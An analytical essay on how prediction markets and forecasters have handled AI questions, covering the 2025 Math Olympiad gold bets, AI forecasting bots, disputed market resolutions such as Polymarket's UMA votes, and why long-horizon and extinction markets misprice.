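In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected smoother progress than Yudkowsky did. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at any Olympiad up to 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

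They staked credibility instead of money. Christiano measured the stake in bits, where each bit means an observer should double the weight given to one forecaster relative to the other. Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8), or 1 bit, if there was a gold, and Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit, if there wasn't. The result could therefore change their relative weight by at most a factor of two, and Yudkowsky could win despite giving gold only a 16% chance.

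Austin Chen opened a market on the same question. One early trader pushed the price from 58% down to 40% and still thought it was far too high, but said that pushing it lower would lock up his play money for years. The early price was much closer to the truth than either man's forecast, but partly because people who disagreed with it had little reason to move it.

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its systems had reached silver-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* shows a 20-point rise next to a premature article about the result and a 30-point rise next to the announcement, after which the price was near 70%. It had reached 85% by early 2025 and was 82% in a copy of the page from May 2025. A trader asked there what the case for NO still was, and someone replied that AI systems were weak at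 combinatorics and that DeepMind's had needed days, while the rules allowed only hours.

The price then fell, and on 12 July, three days before the exam, it was 45%, in a market with 2,900 traders and Ṁ5 million of trading. By then Christiano had posted that he would concede only if the developers finished the system before the contest, ran it within the time limit and got no partial credit for incomplete proofs. These strict conditions may have discouraged some buyers. But much of the doubt was evidently about whether an AI could do the mathematics, because a separate Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, stood at 52% before the contest. That market had 216 traders, relied on published reports and needed no ruling from either man.

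Days later, in a statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The market price rose to 93% on this claim. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the model worked under the contestants' time limits without tools or internet access, and Google DeepMind announced its own gold the following Monday.

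Chen ruled that the market would resolve YES if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged the result, even if the other disagreed. This rule made YES more likely in a borderline case. If each man had an independent 60% chance of accepting the result, the chance that at least one would accept it is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. The market apparently resolved YES, since a trader who had bet on gold later reported a profit of Ṁ106 and 537th place among its top traders.

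The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists. Both groups gave this outcome a very low chance.

| Forecast of Olympiad gold by 2025 | When | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
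| Tournament superforecasters | June–October 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | 0.85 |
| Tournament domain experts | June–October 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | 16% | 0.71 |
| Manifold, after early selling | 2022 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Manifold | May 2025 | 82% | 0.03 |
| Manifold | 12 July 2025 | 45% | 0.30 |
| Manifold, after OpenAI's claim | July 2025 | 93% | 0.005 |

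The exact conditions differed slightly, and traders in 2025 knew far more than anyone in 2022, but the fall between May and July still looks like a mistake. In Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO*, an analyst recalls writing in the spring that models already had much of what they needed for such problems. When testers gave the 2025 problems to models released before the contest, the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved one and came fairly close on two more.

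People who correctly predicted the gold medal could still lose money. Polymarket's contract named two organised prize competitions as its sources, so a company's announcement didn't settle it. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* shows $1 million of trading by 929 people, with late buyers paying a tenth of a cent for YES. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved NO on 29 July, with its creator citing tests in which no publicly accessible model came close to gold.

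### Errors in both directions

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored forecasts on four of the tournament's AI benchmarks: the Olympiad, MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (the multiple-choice exam in Metaculus's AGI checklist) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

| Benchmark result | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
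| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models raised all four scores at once, so the four misses are perhaps closer to one large mistake about language models than to four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 3 in 100,000 chance that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

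Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark scores that the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI every year. His latest example is that in the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that an AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. He adds that some experts see no real anomaly. A list of surprises leaves out forecasts that were forgotten because nothing happened.

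Several of the apparent errors concerned AGI. For example, Polymarket's traders gave a 27% chance that OpenAI would announce it in 2025. OpenAI didn't, but that price may not have been an error, since events with a 27% chance should fail to happen 73% of the time. Its Brier score was a respectable 0.07, where 0 is perfect. A clearer error was Metaculus's (2026) extrapolation in February 2026 that AI models could overtake its own community's forecasts by April. In May the models were still slightly behind.

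The tournament's forecasters also expected too much of green technology. By 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air were capturing 0.01 million tonnes a year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. One company can raise a benchmark score by training a better model, while a carbon-capture industry has to build plants, which may partly explain why forecasters underestimated AI benchmarks but not green technology. If so, they may underestimate how soon AI will do well on tests and overestimate how soon it will change the economy, though only a handful of questions support this so far.

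### When the forecasters are machines

By late 2026 some of the best forecasters on general questions were AI systems. These were usually language models that a start-up had equipped to search for news, split a question into parts and combine several estimates. They improved faster than many people expected. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported in October 2025 that superforecasters still led. It also mentioned a podcast on which Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to catch up and Tyler Cowen predicted one or two.

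The Forecasting Research Institute's test, ForecastBench, draws half its questions from statistical series and half from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and a RAND forecasting site. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on the market questions. The institute cautioned that the superforecasters had last submitted forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable with time. It also noted that the systems' margins of error overlapped heavily with those of the superforecasters.

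Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the claim in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the institute was comparing improving machines with a measure of human performance from two years earlier. The company has an obvious interest in the dispute, but the institute conceded the point and planned a new round with human forecasters for the autumn.

A more telling problem with the market questions, raised by Dominus (2026) in *The copier line*, is that ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price, so an entrant can do well by copying it. Of 527 entrants, 442 scored worse than the price, and none beat it by a statistically significant margin after Dominus corrected for the number of entrants. Without that correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters who were all exactly as good as the price would pass a standard 5% test by luck. Cassi AI and the superforecasters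 came closest to beating the price. The result is good evidence for the accuracy of market prices on short questions, and it makes matching the price on those questions less impressive.

Metaculus has run its own comparisons of bots and professional forecasters on questions whose answers nobody yet knew. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes four quarterly contests, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second of 2025, between a team of professionals and a team of the best bots. The professionals won all four, by 11, 9, 18 and 20 points on a scale where zero means equal skill, though the 9-point lead was small enough to be chance. Individual bots still trailed the professionals in May 2026. According to the same synthesis, most earlier claims of parity are doubtful because researchers tested models on past questions, whose answers a model can find or remember.

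Four months later, a bot won the Metaculus Cup, a public tournament that asks humans and bots about fifty questions a season. In the spring of 2026, humans had taken the first two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen had come third. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Bots finished first, second and fifth when it ended on 5 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Luck plays a large part over fifty questions. Preseen's bot had fallen to about 40th by the middle of the summer, and only two of the spring's ten best humans were in the top ten again. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen compared such results to exhibition matches.

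The start-ups' profits are harder to judge. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the exchange's history, according to Hindustan Times. FutureSearch, whose bot came fifth in the summer Cup, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio. The company also says it beat the stock market by 25%, a claim Astral Codex Ten believed while allowing that the result could be luck. Founders rarely mention losing bots at conferences, so the winners' returns don't show what a typical bot earns.

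These profits can be real even though nobody reliably beats the market price on ForecastBench. Entrants there have to forecast every question, while a trader can bet only on markets that look mispriced. A bot can also check hundreds of small markets a week that no human would find worth the time. But these mispricings run out, and the man behind the $1.94 million doubted he could repeat it because his program had already taken most of the easy profits.

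As bots do more of the trading, prices may become more accurate but reflect people's beliefs less closely. Suppose twenty people with $1,000 each think an event has a 30% chance, and a program with $20,000 estimates 10%. If each trader bets a share of their money proportional to the gap between their estimate and the price, as in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, the price will be 20%, which matches no trader's estimate. If the program wins, it will have more money to bet, and its estimate will affect later prices more. A Preseen founder told The Straits Times (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*) that AI systems will soon dominate Kalshi and Polymarket. He sells such a system, but traders do have a clear incentive to use one.

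Human forecasters now also use AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. If many people and bots consult similar models, one model's mistake can appear in hundreds of apparently separate forecasts. This is a particular worry on AI questions, because models, like people, have so far tended to underestimate progress. Thinly traded Manifold markets on AGI offer so little profit that they may not attract commercial bots, though hobbyists may still run bots there.

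### From next month to AGI

Accuracy on short-term questions is little help in deciding whose forecasts about AGI to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the same people forecast events a few years away and risks up to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on the long-run risks. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

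On the short-term questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, but on the four AI benchmarks the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. Knowledge of AI seems to have helped where general forecasting skill did not, though both groups thought the results unlikely.

Another reason for doubt is that forecasters can usually score well on short questions by being cautious, because most things change slowly over a year or two. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much better than a typical individual's and perhaps slightly better than predicting no change, but it did not beat extending the trend. AGI would be a very large change, so a forecaster who always bets against large changes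 will score well every year until AGI arrives and then be wrong about the most important question.

The AI forecasters have the same gap in their record. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the benchmark's resolved questions are mostly those with the shortest horizons. The classic finding in favour of superforecasters, which Hindustan Times attributes to Barbara Mellers and colleagues, is that they could predict events 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Even 300 days is much shorter than the four years until Metaculus's median date for its harder AGI question.

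A good record is therefore a reason to trust a busy market about next month's model release, but only a weak reason to trust the same site's date for AGI. There is no simple way to correct for past errors, because forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, while traders bet on an AGI announcement that didn't come. The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.

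## What happens when people disagree about whether the event occurred?

The superforecasters' 1% is strictly a forecast of what Bostrom will say, not of whether AGI will exist. Market prices have the same limitation, because a YES share pays when somebody rules that the event happened, whether or not it did. A sensible trader therefore tries to predict the ruling.

### A price forecasts the ruling

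If traders allow for mistakes, the price of YES should be

price = P(event) × P(YES ruling if it happened) + P(no event) × P(YES ruling if it did not)

Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the judge has a 90% chance of ruling YES. If it doesn't, the judge still has a 15% chance of ruling YES, perhaps because something similar happened and the wording was loose. The price is then

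0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.18 + 0.12 = 30%

Two-fifths of that price comes from the chance of a mistaken YES. With the same judge, a 1% event would trade at about 16%, and a 90% event at 82.5%. Unreliable judging therefore distorts the prices of unlikely events most, and many AI questions are about such events.

A reader can work back from the price to the event's probability only by guessing how reliable the judge is. If the chance of a mistaken YES is 5% instead of 15%, a price of 30% implies that the event has a 29% chance. If the chance of a mistaken YES is 25%, the same price implies an 8% chance. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* describes the prices of badly judged contracts as a murky mix of the outcome's probability and traders' beliefs about the ruling.

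The formula also requires that there be a fact about whether the event happened, which is doubtful for AGI. Two traders can agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, in which case "P(event)" has a different value for each definition.

### Who decides

A Manifold creator who settles her own question knows what she meant, but she may leave the site, bet in her own market or write rules that nobody could apply. Manifold's *Will AGI AI be released after 2027* resolves YES if a credible announcement of AGI comes after 31 December 2027, and NO if none comes by the end of 2027. An announcement in 2029 would meet both conditions, and one in 2026 would meet neither. Four traders had put YES at 60% by December 2025, but it is hard to know how they interpreted the rules. Moderators can step in, but they would have to rewrite this question before settling it.

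At Kalshi, a staff member decides. This is quick, but the usual complaint is that the staff follow the rules too literally. Astral Codex Ten cites a contract on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars, which Kalshi had promised to settle when a major news source published the figure. The New York Times published a number within minutes and a higher one the next day. Kalshi kept to the first number, so traders who had correctly forecast the final figure lost.

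Metaculus's staff resolve most of its questions and can annul a question if its wording turns out to be flawed. Nobody loses money there, so fewer people have a reason to lobby the staff, though a wrong ruling still damages good forecasters' scores. A panel of three decides disputes on its AGI questions.

Polymarket hands the job to a system called the UMA oracle, which anyone can use. Polymarket's *Resolution* sets out the steps:

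1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. A wrong or premature proposal costs the whole bond.
2. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to post a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the proposal stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. A challenge leads to a second proposal, which people can also challenge.
4. If someone does, both sides argue their case in UMA's online chat for 24 to 48 hours.
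5. Holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token, vote for about 48 hours. Besides YES and NO they can choose "too early" or, rarely, a 50-50 split that pays 50 cents on every share.

A disputed question takes four to six days to resolve. The winner of the vote gets her bond back plus half of the loser's, so a challenger gains $375 if she wins and loses her $750 bond if she doesn't. If she has no bet in the market, a challenge is worthwhile only if she thinks she has more than a two-thirds chance of winning. But for someone with $100,000 at stake, $750 is very little to risk for another chance at a favorable ruling.

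According to Astral Codex Ten, voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to those on the winning side, so each voter does best by joining the majority she expects. For example, a voter who is 80% sure that the right answer is YES but expects most votes to go to NO should vote NO to avoid losing tokens. Economists call this kind of situation a Keynesian beauty contest, after a newspaper competition in which readers win by choosing the faces that most other readers choose.

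The truth is usually the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. The token would also lose value if people stopped trusting the votes, so UMA's defenders, quoted by Craig in DL News, say that voters have a strong incentive to protect the system's long-run health. But that incentive is weaker for a voter who has also bet on the outcome. Someone with $2 million in tokens and $500,000 riding on a false YES loses $200,000 if the ruling cuts the token's price by a tenth, and still comes out $300,000 ahead. Miller (2026), in *Understanding the Financial Dynamics of Polymarket's Dispute Resolution*, puts the share of judges with financial ties to outcomes at almost 20%. The figure doesn't show that they vote for their own bets, but most courts would disqualify a judge who had a financial stake in a case.

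Polymarket has more power than this procedure suggests. It can publish "additional context" after trading has begun, provided the question keeps its basic intent. When it states an opinion, voters nearly always vote accordingly, because each expects the others to do the same.

### A suit and a mineral deal

In May 2025 Polymarket opened a contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He had dressed in military style since the Russian invasion. In June he went to a NATO summit in what 404 Media described as a tailored jacket and button-up shirt, and the BBC and other outlets called the outfit a suit. UMA's voters had already decided in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*.

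In three votes between late June and early July, YES never got more than 7.3% of the voting power, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. These figures contradict Astral Codex Ten's claim that the voters switched sides several times before settling on NO. That impression may come from a YES proposal that stood briefly on 1 July before somebody disputed it. The contract paid NO on 8 July, after $242 million of trading, and angry traders accused large token holders of rigging the result.

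The 93% majority is weak evidence about the jacket. It is a share of tokens, not of people, and anyone who remembered the May ruling had reason to expect NO to win and to vote accordingly. Still, NO was defensible. A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people would not think of it as one. The rules relied on a consensus of credible reporting, and reporters disagreed.

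Traders on Polymarket bet $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April 2025. The price of YES rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March (CoinDesk, 2025), and the contract paid YES even though no official agreement existed. A trader who had correctly bought NO at 91 cents lost the whole stake.

Accounts of how this happened differ. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* blames a single large token holder. In Astral Codex Ten's account, a group of YES holders argued that an apparent agreement in February had counted after all, although voters had rejected it at the time. They did this while Polymarket's staff were away and few people were voting. With two minutes left, an employee announced that the answer should be NO, but it was too late to change the vote.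 Polymarket, which liked to be on the winning side, then switched its opinion to YES. The final vote was 99% for YES. Polymarket later conceded that the ruling was premature but refused refunds.

Both accounts could be partly right. A large holder's votes would have helped convince others that YES would win, and the penalty for losing would then have pushed honest voters to vote YES too.

Better wording, such as naming a tailor to judge the suit, might have prevented the first dispute. It would have done little for the mineral deal, because a careful reader could already find the right answer and the voters chose another. In the formula, people could not agree on P(event) for the suit. P(event) for the mineral deal was close to zero, but the chance of a mistaken YES turned out to be much higher than traders had thought.

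Sometimes the rules are clear and the judges follow them, but the source they rely on is wrong. One contract on the end of the American government shutdown depended on the website of a federal personnel office. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November 2025, but the office didn't update its page until the 13th, so traders who had correctly bet on the 12th lost. In another case, someone at a research institute altered its map of the war in Ukraine to show that Russia had captured a town. Polymarket paid traders who had bet YES, and the institute then disowned the change.

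Such cases are rare. Polymarket settles about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi nearly five thousand. Astral Codex Ten counts the mineral deal as the only outright breakdown among the disputes it reviewed. But most of these contracts are about things like football scores, which are much easier to judge than whether AGI has arrived.

### Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), which cites Axios for that remark, adds that he left the judgement to his listeners and then said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reports a more tentative prediction from him, that people will one day date the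 creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI a very poorly defined term.

*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived with Astra, which had been trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. It was his second such declaration of the year, and TechSpot (2026) suspected him of trying to sell more chips.

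Whether any of this counts as OpenAI announcing AGI depends on the wording of each contract. The OpenAI contract that Solflare displays, apparently Kalshi's, has a one-sentence rule. Solflare also displays *When will any company achieve AGI?*, whose longer rule, also apparently Kalshi's, excludes phrases such as "AGI-like" and "near-AGI". Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, which resolved NO in August 2025, had much looser rules.

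| Contract | What it requires | Would Brockman's remarks be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | Arguable, since he is its president but gave a personal view |
| Any company announces AGI | An official and explicit statement that the company itself has achieved AGI | Probably not |
| OpenAI option in Manifold's AI-managed market | An explicit claim in an official statement from authorised representatives | Probably not |
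| Manifold's GPT-5 question, if its rules applied to Astra | A statement by OpenAI at release, which may come from key executives | Quite possibly |

Huang's post meets none of these conditions, because he was speaking about another company's model. "AGI era" isn't among the phrases the longer rule excludes, which shows how hard it is to predict what an executive will say. Four days after the launch, Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still covered what bettors expected OpenAI to announce before 2027, so Brockman's words had evidently not ended the betting.

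The market price is particularly easy to misread after such a remark. Suppose traders see a 15% chance that the judge will accept Brockman's words, and otherwise a 10% chance that OpenAI will make a plain announcement by the end of the year. YES is then worth 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.10, or 23.5%. More than half of that depends on how one employee interprets a remark that is already public.

Executives may also use the term "AGI" more freely now that less money depends on it, so traders will probably see more borderline statements. Until April 2026, a finding that OpenAI had reached AGI would have ended its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. Under the new terms, the payments run through 2030 regardless of technical progress, and Brockman pointed out that AGI no longer triggers anything in the contract.

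Astra's launch settled even less for questions about ability than for questions about announcements. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Tech Trenches points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of such work across 44 occupations. A good GDPval score wouldn't have proved that Astra was AGI, but it would have given a judge applying the charter's definition some evidence.

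### Longer rules, panels and polls

Most people who lose on a technicality want longer rules. Longer rules prevent disagreement about cases the writer foresaw, but they also add terms for people to disagree about. The Manifold market on AGI by 2030 requires, among other things, expert-level performance on a "broad range" of tasks and the ability to learn new ones with "minimal instruction". If each of its four conditions has an independent 10% chance of causing a dispute, the chance of at least one dispute is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

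Long rules can also be strict on one point and lax on another. The contract on any company announcing AGI has strict rules for the wording of the announcement but accepts almost any firm that two major news outlets have covered. A start-up looking for attention could therefore resolve it to YES with a press release. This may partly explain why YES on an announcement before 2030 stood at 71% in June 2026, while the contract on OpenAI alone had stood at 44% in April.

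Expert panels guard against a judge who doesn't understand the subject. If three experts each have an independent 10% chance of error, their majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But AI experts seldom err independently, and many have a stake in the outcome. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required the agreement of "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet because they thought such experts were biased. Huang and Brockman would both qualify as industry experts, and both have a stake.

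Finance has long tested the same idea with credit default swaps, a kind of insurance on debt. Committees of major market participants decide whether the borrower has defaulted. According to a16z crypto, critics accuse these committees of secrecy, conflicts of interest and inconsistency. The Olympiad market avoided secrecy but leaned towards YES, because the word of either of two named rivals was enough for that result.

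If a later poll settles the market, the outcome doesn't depend on one judge's whims. But traders are then betting on how people use a word, and the voters may own shares in the market. Manifold's voters, unlike UMA's, don't risk losing tokens if they vote dishonestly.

### Splitting, cancelling and postponing

On Manifold a creator can resolve a yes/no market to a percentage, and UMA's voters can split the money 50-50. This spares traders from losing everything on an honest ambiguity, but the price stops being a probability. If traders expect a 10% chance of YES, a 50% chance of NO and a 40% chance of an even split, YES is worth

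0.1 × $1 + 0.4 × $0.50 = 30 cents

even though the chance of a clear YES is one in ten. Judges may also be reluctant to use the option. In the last vote on Zelensky's suit, which was about as ambiguous as a question can be, the split got 0.02% of the voting power.

Cancelling the market and returning the bets avoids rewarding anyone for luck. If the 40% in the same example were a chance of cancellation, buyers would ignore it because they would get their money back, and YES would trade at 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%. But cancellation gives losing traders a reason to call the question unclear. It also leaves traders who researched the question with nothing for their work, so they may avoid the questions that most need research.

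Some questions resolve according to another forecast rather than the event itself. A Manifold market about AI in 2026 includes the option that Metaculus "will predict AGI before 2030" at some point that year. Nobody has to decide what AGI is, and the answer comes soon. Metaculus's estimate was May 2033 in December 2025, and by 26 October 2026 the median for its harder AGI question was still ten months too late to meet the condition. However, traders are betting on opinion, including any mistake the forecasters share. They may also try to move the forecast they are betting on, especially if it comes from a thinly traded market.

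The same market includes the option of a pause in AI development, which counts only if frontier companies agree among themselves to stop advancing capabilities. OpenAI's pause in training Astra in the summer of 2026 therefore did not qualify on its own. Someone who bet on a pause because they expected a frightening accident might have been right about the accident and still lost the bet.

### Language models as judges

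a16z crypto proposes that language models, combined with cryptocurrency technology, could settle contracts cheaply, openly and without favouring anyone. It invests in cryptocurrency companies, so it has an interest in the idea. A model with no bets of its own would remove the conflict of interest that troubles UMA. Astral Codex Ten is more interested in models as writers of rules, because they don't get bored listing edge cases, and jokes that it will be fun the first time one hallucinates.

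*AI Singularity (props)*, the Manifold market that an AI system manages, shows the appeal and the problem. The system searches the web before it adds options, clarifies rules or settles bets. When a user asked in March 2026 what counted as announcing AGI, it gave detailed criteria for four companies in a single reply, basing each on the company's own definition and excluding rumours and unverified posts. For Anthropic it cited "Autonomous Scaling Levels (ASL)", but ASL actually stands for AI Safety Level, which grades the precautions a model requires and doesn't define AGI.

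The mistake may never matter, because the option mainly depends on an explicit announcement, but it became part of the rules. So did the mismatch between the treaty option's title and its criteria, and anyone betting on that option has to guess whether the system will follow the title or the criteria. The system named Manifold's human moderators as the final judges of ambiguous cases on that option.

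Manifold's *Prediction markets advocated as system architecture in 2026?* uses a model more simply. On 31 December its creator will ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, whether any of twenty prominent people recommended prediction markets during the year as a tool for engineering work. The list includes Beff Jezos and Musk. In March 2026 YES stood at 15%, with six traders. The creator published his question for Grok in advance, so he has less room to change its meaning later.

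When he tried it early, Grok answered no because it had found no evidence. The method's weakness is that if Grok overlooks a recommendation, in a podcast interview for example, it treats the recommendation as if it was never made. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone on the list makes such a recommendation, and that Grok would find a real one 60% of the time and invent one 5% of the time when there is none. YES is then worth 0.12 + 0.04, or 16%, which is close to the actual price but below the 20% chance of the event. The result may also depend on which version of Grok is running that day and how many times the creator asks.

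An AI model used to settle a contract about AGI might not be neutral. If a contract on OpenAI's claims were settled by an OpenAI model, the company could influence the ruling through training, without placing a bet. Using several models from rival companies would be safer, though they may share the same errors.

### Strict or loose

Strict criteria are easier to judge, but they can miss what people care about. With Metaculus's ageing checklists, for instance, a real AGI could go unrecognised until somebody runs the tests. Strict criteria can also be too easy to meet. One Manifold market is about whether Metaculus's harder question is too weak, and its creator worries that a rigid model might pass even if it couldn't develop truly new capabilities for itself.

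Loose criteria, such as "AGI as most people understand it", stay close to what people care about but leave room for dispute over how the market should resolve. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI, as she understands it, will arrive by some date. Under a strict rule, she might expect a 50% chance of a YES resolution if it arrives, because the required tests may not be done in time, and a 1% chance if it doesn't. Under a loose rule, she might put those chances at 90% if it arrives and 15% if it doesn't.

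| Rule | Calculation | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 | 11% |
| Loose | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 | 30% |

The same belief about AI produces both prices. For most readers, the strict question is safer to quote if they include its rule, because anyone can see in advance what it leaves out. The loose question's mistakes become clear only when someone has to decide the outcome, as traders who bet on "important" in the White House market found.

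## Can a market price outcomes that are decades away or would end humanity?

Even when the rules are clear and the judge is honest, a market price can mislead because winners have to wait for their money, or because the money will be worth little to them when it comes. Both problems are severe for questions about AI, since many close decades from now and some are about human extinction, which would leave nobody to pay.

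### The cost of waiting

Suppose every trader in a market thinks an event has a 30% chance, the market settles in ten years, and money elsewhere earns 5% a year. A dollar paid in ten years is worth 1 / 1.05¹⁰, or 61 cents, today. A YES share is therefore worth 0.3 × 61, or 18 cents, and a NO share 0.7 × 61, or 43 cents. Traders won't buy YES above 18 cents, and they won't buy NO until YES reaches 57 cents, which brings the price of NO down to 43. The price can stay anywhere between 18% and 57%, although all the traders agree on 30%.

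If d is today's value of a dollar paid at settlement and p is the shared belief, no bet pays at any price between

d × p and 1 − d × (1 − p)

The width of this range is 1 − d, whatever the traders believe.

| Time to settlement | Value of d at 5% a year | Prices at which nobody bets, if all believe 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.95 | 29% to 33% |
| 4 years | 0.82 | 25% to 42% |
| 10 years | 0.61 | 18% to 57% |
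| 74 years | 0.03 | 1% to 98% |

Inside the range, the price stays where the last bettor left it. By 6 June 2025, eight traders had bet Ṁ338 on Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* at least a million deaths, which closes in 2100. On 7 February 2026, the number of traders, the amount bet and all eight prices were the same, though AI had advanced a good deal in those eight months.

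When traders disagree about a distant outcome, only those with strong views have reason to bet. If a ten-year market is priced at 50%, buying YES makes sense only for someone who puts the chance above 81%, and buying NO only for someone who puts it below 19%.

If the exchange invested the dollar behind each pair of YES and NO shares at 3% a year and paid the winner the interest, the ten-year range would shrink to between 25% and 42%. At 5%, it would disappear. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues for paying interest for this reason and says that Kalshi and Polymarket already do.

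Manifold has mostly relied on loans instead. Under the system the essay describes, a trader gets back 1% of her remaining stake each day as an interest-free loan, which she repays at settlement. In the essay's example, someone who discounts the future by 1% a day bets Ṁ100 on a fair coin that settles in a week. The bet is worth −Ṁ6.8 to her without loans, −Ṁ6.6 with them and −Ṁ0.07 with interest of 1% a day. But a week is too short for loans to return much of the stake, and few people discount the future that steeply. In the ten-year market, loans would return nearly the whole stake within a year, and the range would shrink to about 29% to 31%.

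That calculation assumes unlimited free borrowing, which Manifold doesn't offer. In January 2026 Manifold began paying 5% annual interest on positions, but it stopped before the end of the month, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect the interest. One user had said in a comment on *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026) that he would open a market called "resolves YES" and put nearly his entire balance in it. Manifold brought back its free daily loans, but capped each user's total borrowing at their net worth unless they paid for a higher limit. One trader at the cap complained that he had no mana to bet on a three-year market where he saw a return of more than 5%. The daily interest on the paid loans compounds to nearly 12% a year, so they are too expensive for most long bets. Loans therefore help small accounts more than the heavy traders who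 might otherwise correct prices on distant outcomes.

Another user doubted that any of this arithmetic explains why people avoid long markets. He thought the lack of feedback and uncertainty about whether Manifold would still exist in 2029 were bigger obstacles.

### A bet nobody can collect

Extinction adds a problem that interest can't fix. A YES share on human extinction is worthless to a trader who cares only about her winnings, even if she is sure that extinction will happen, because YES pays only if she is dead and she can collect only on NO.

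Suppose traders lose nothing by waiting, and ninety of them put the risk at 20% while ten put it at 1%. The ninety won't buy YES at any price. The ten will buy NO until the price reaches 1% or they run out of mana, so the price moves towards the estimate of the least worried traders. On an order book, nobody would take the other side of their bets, but Manifold's automated market maker will always sell them NO.

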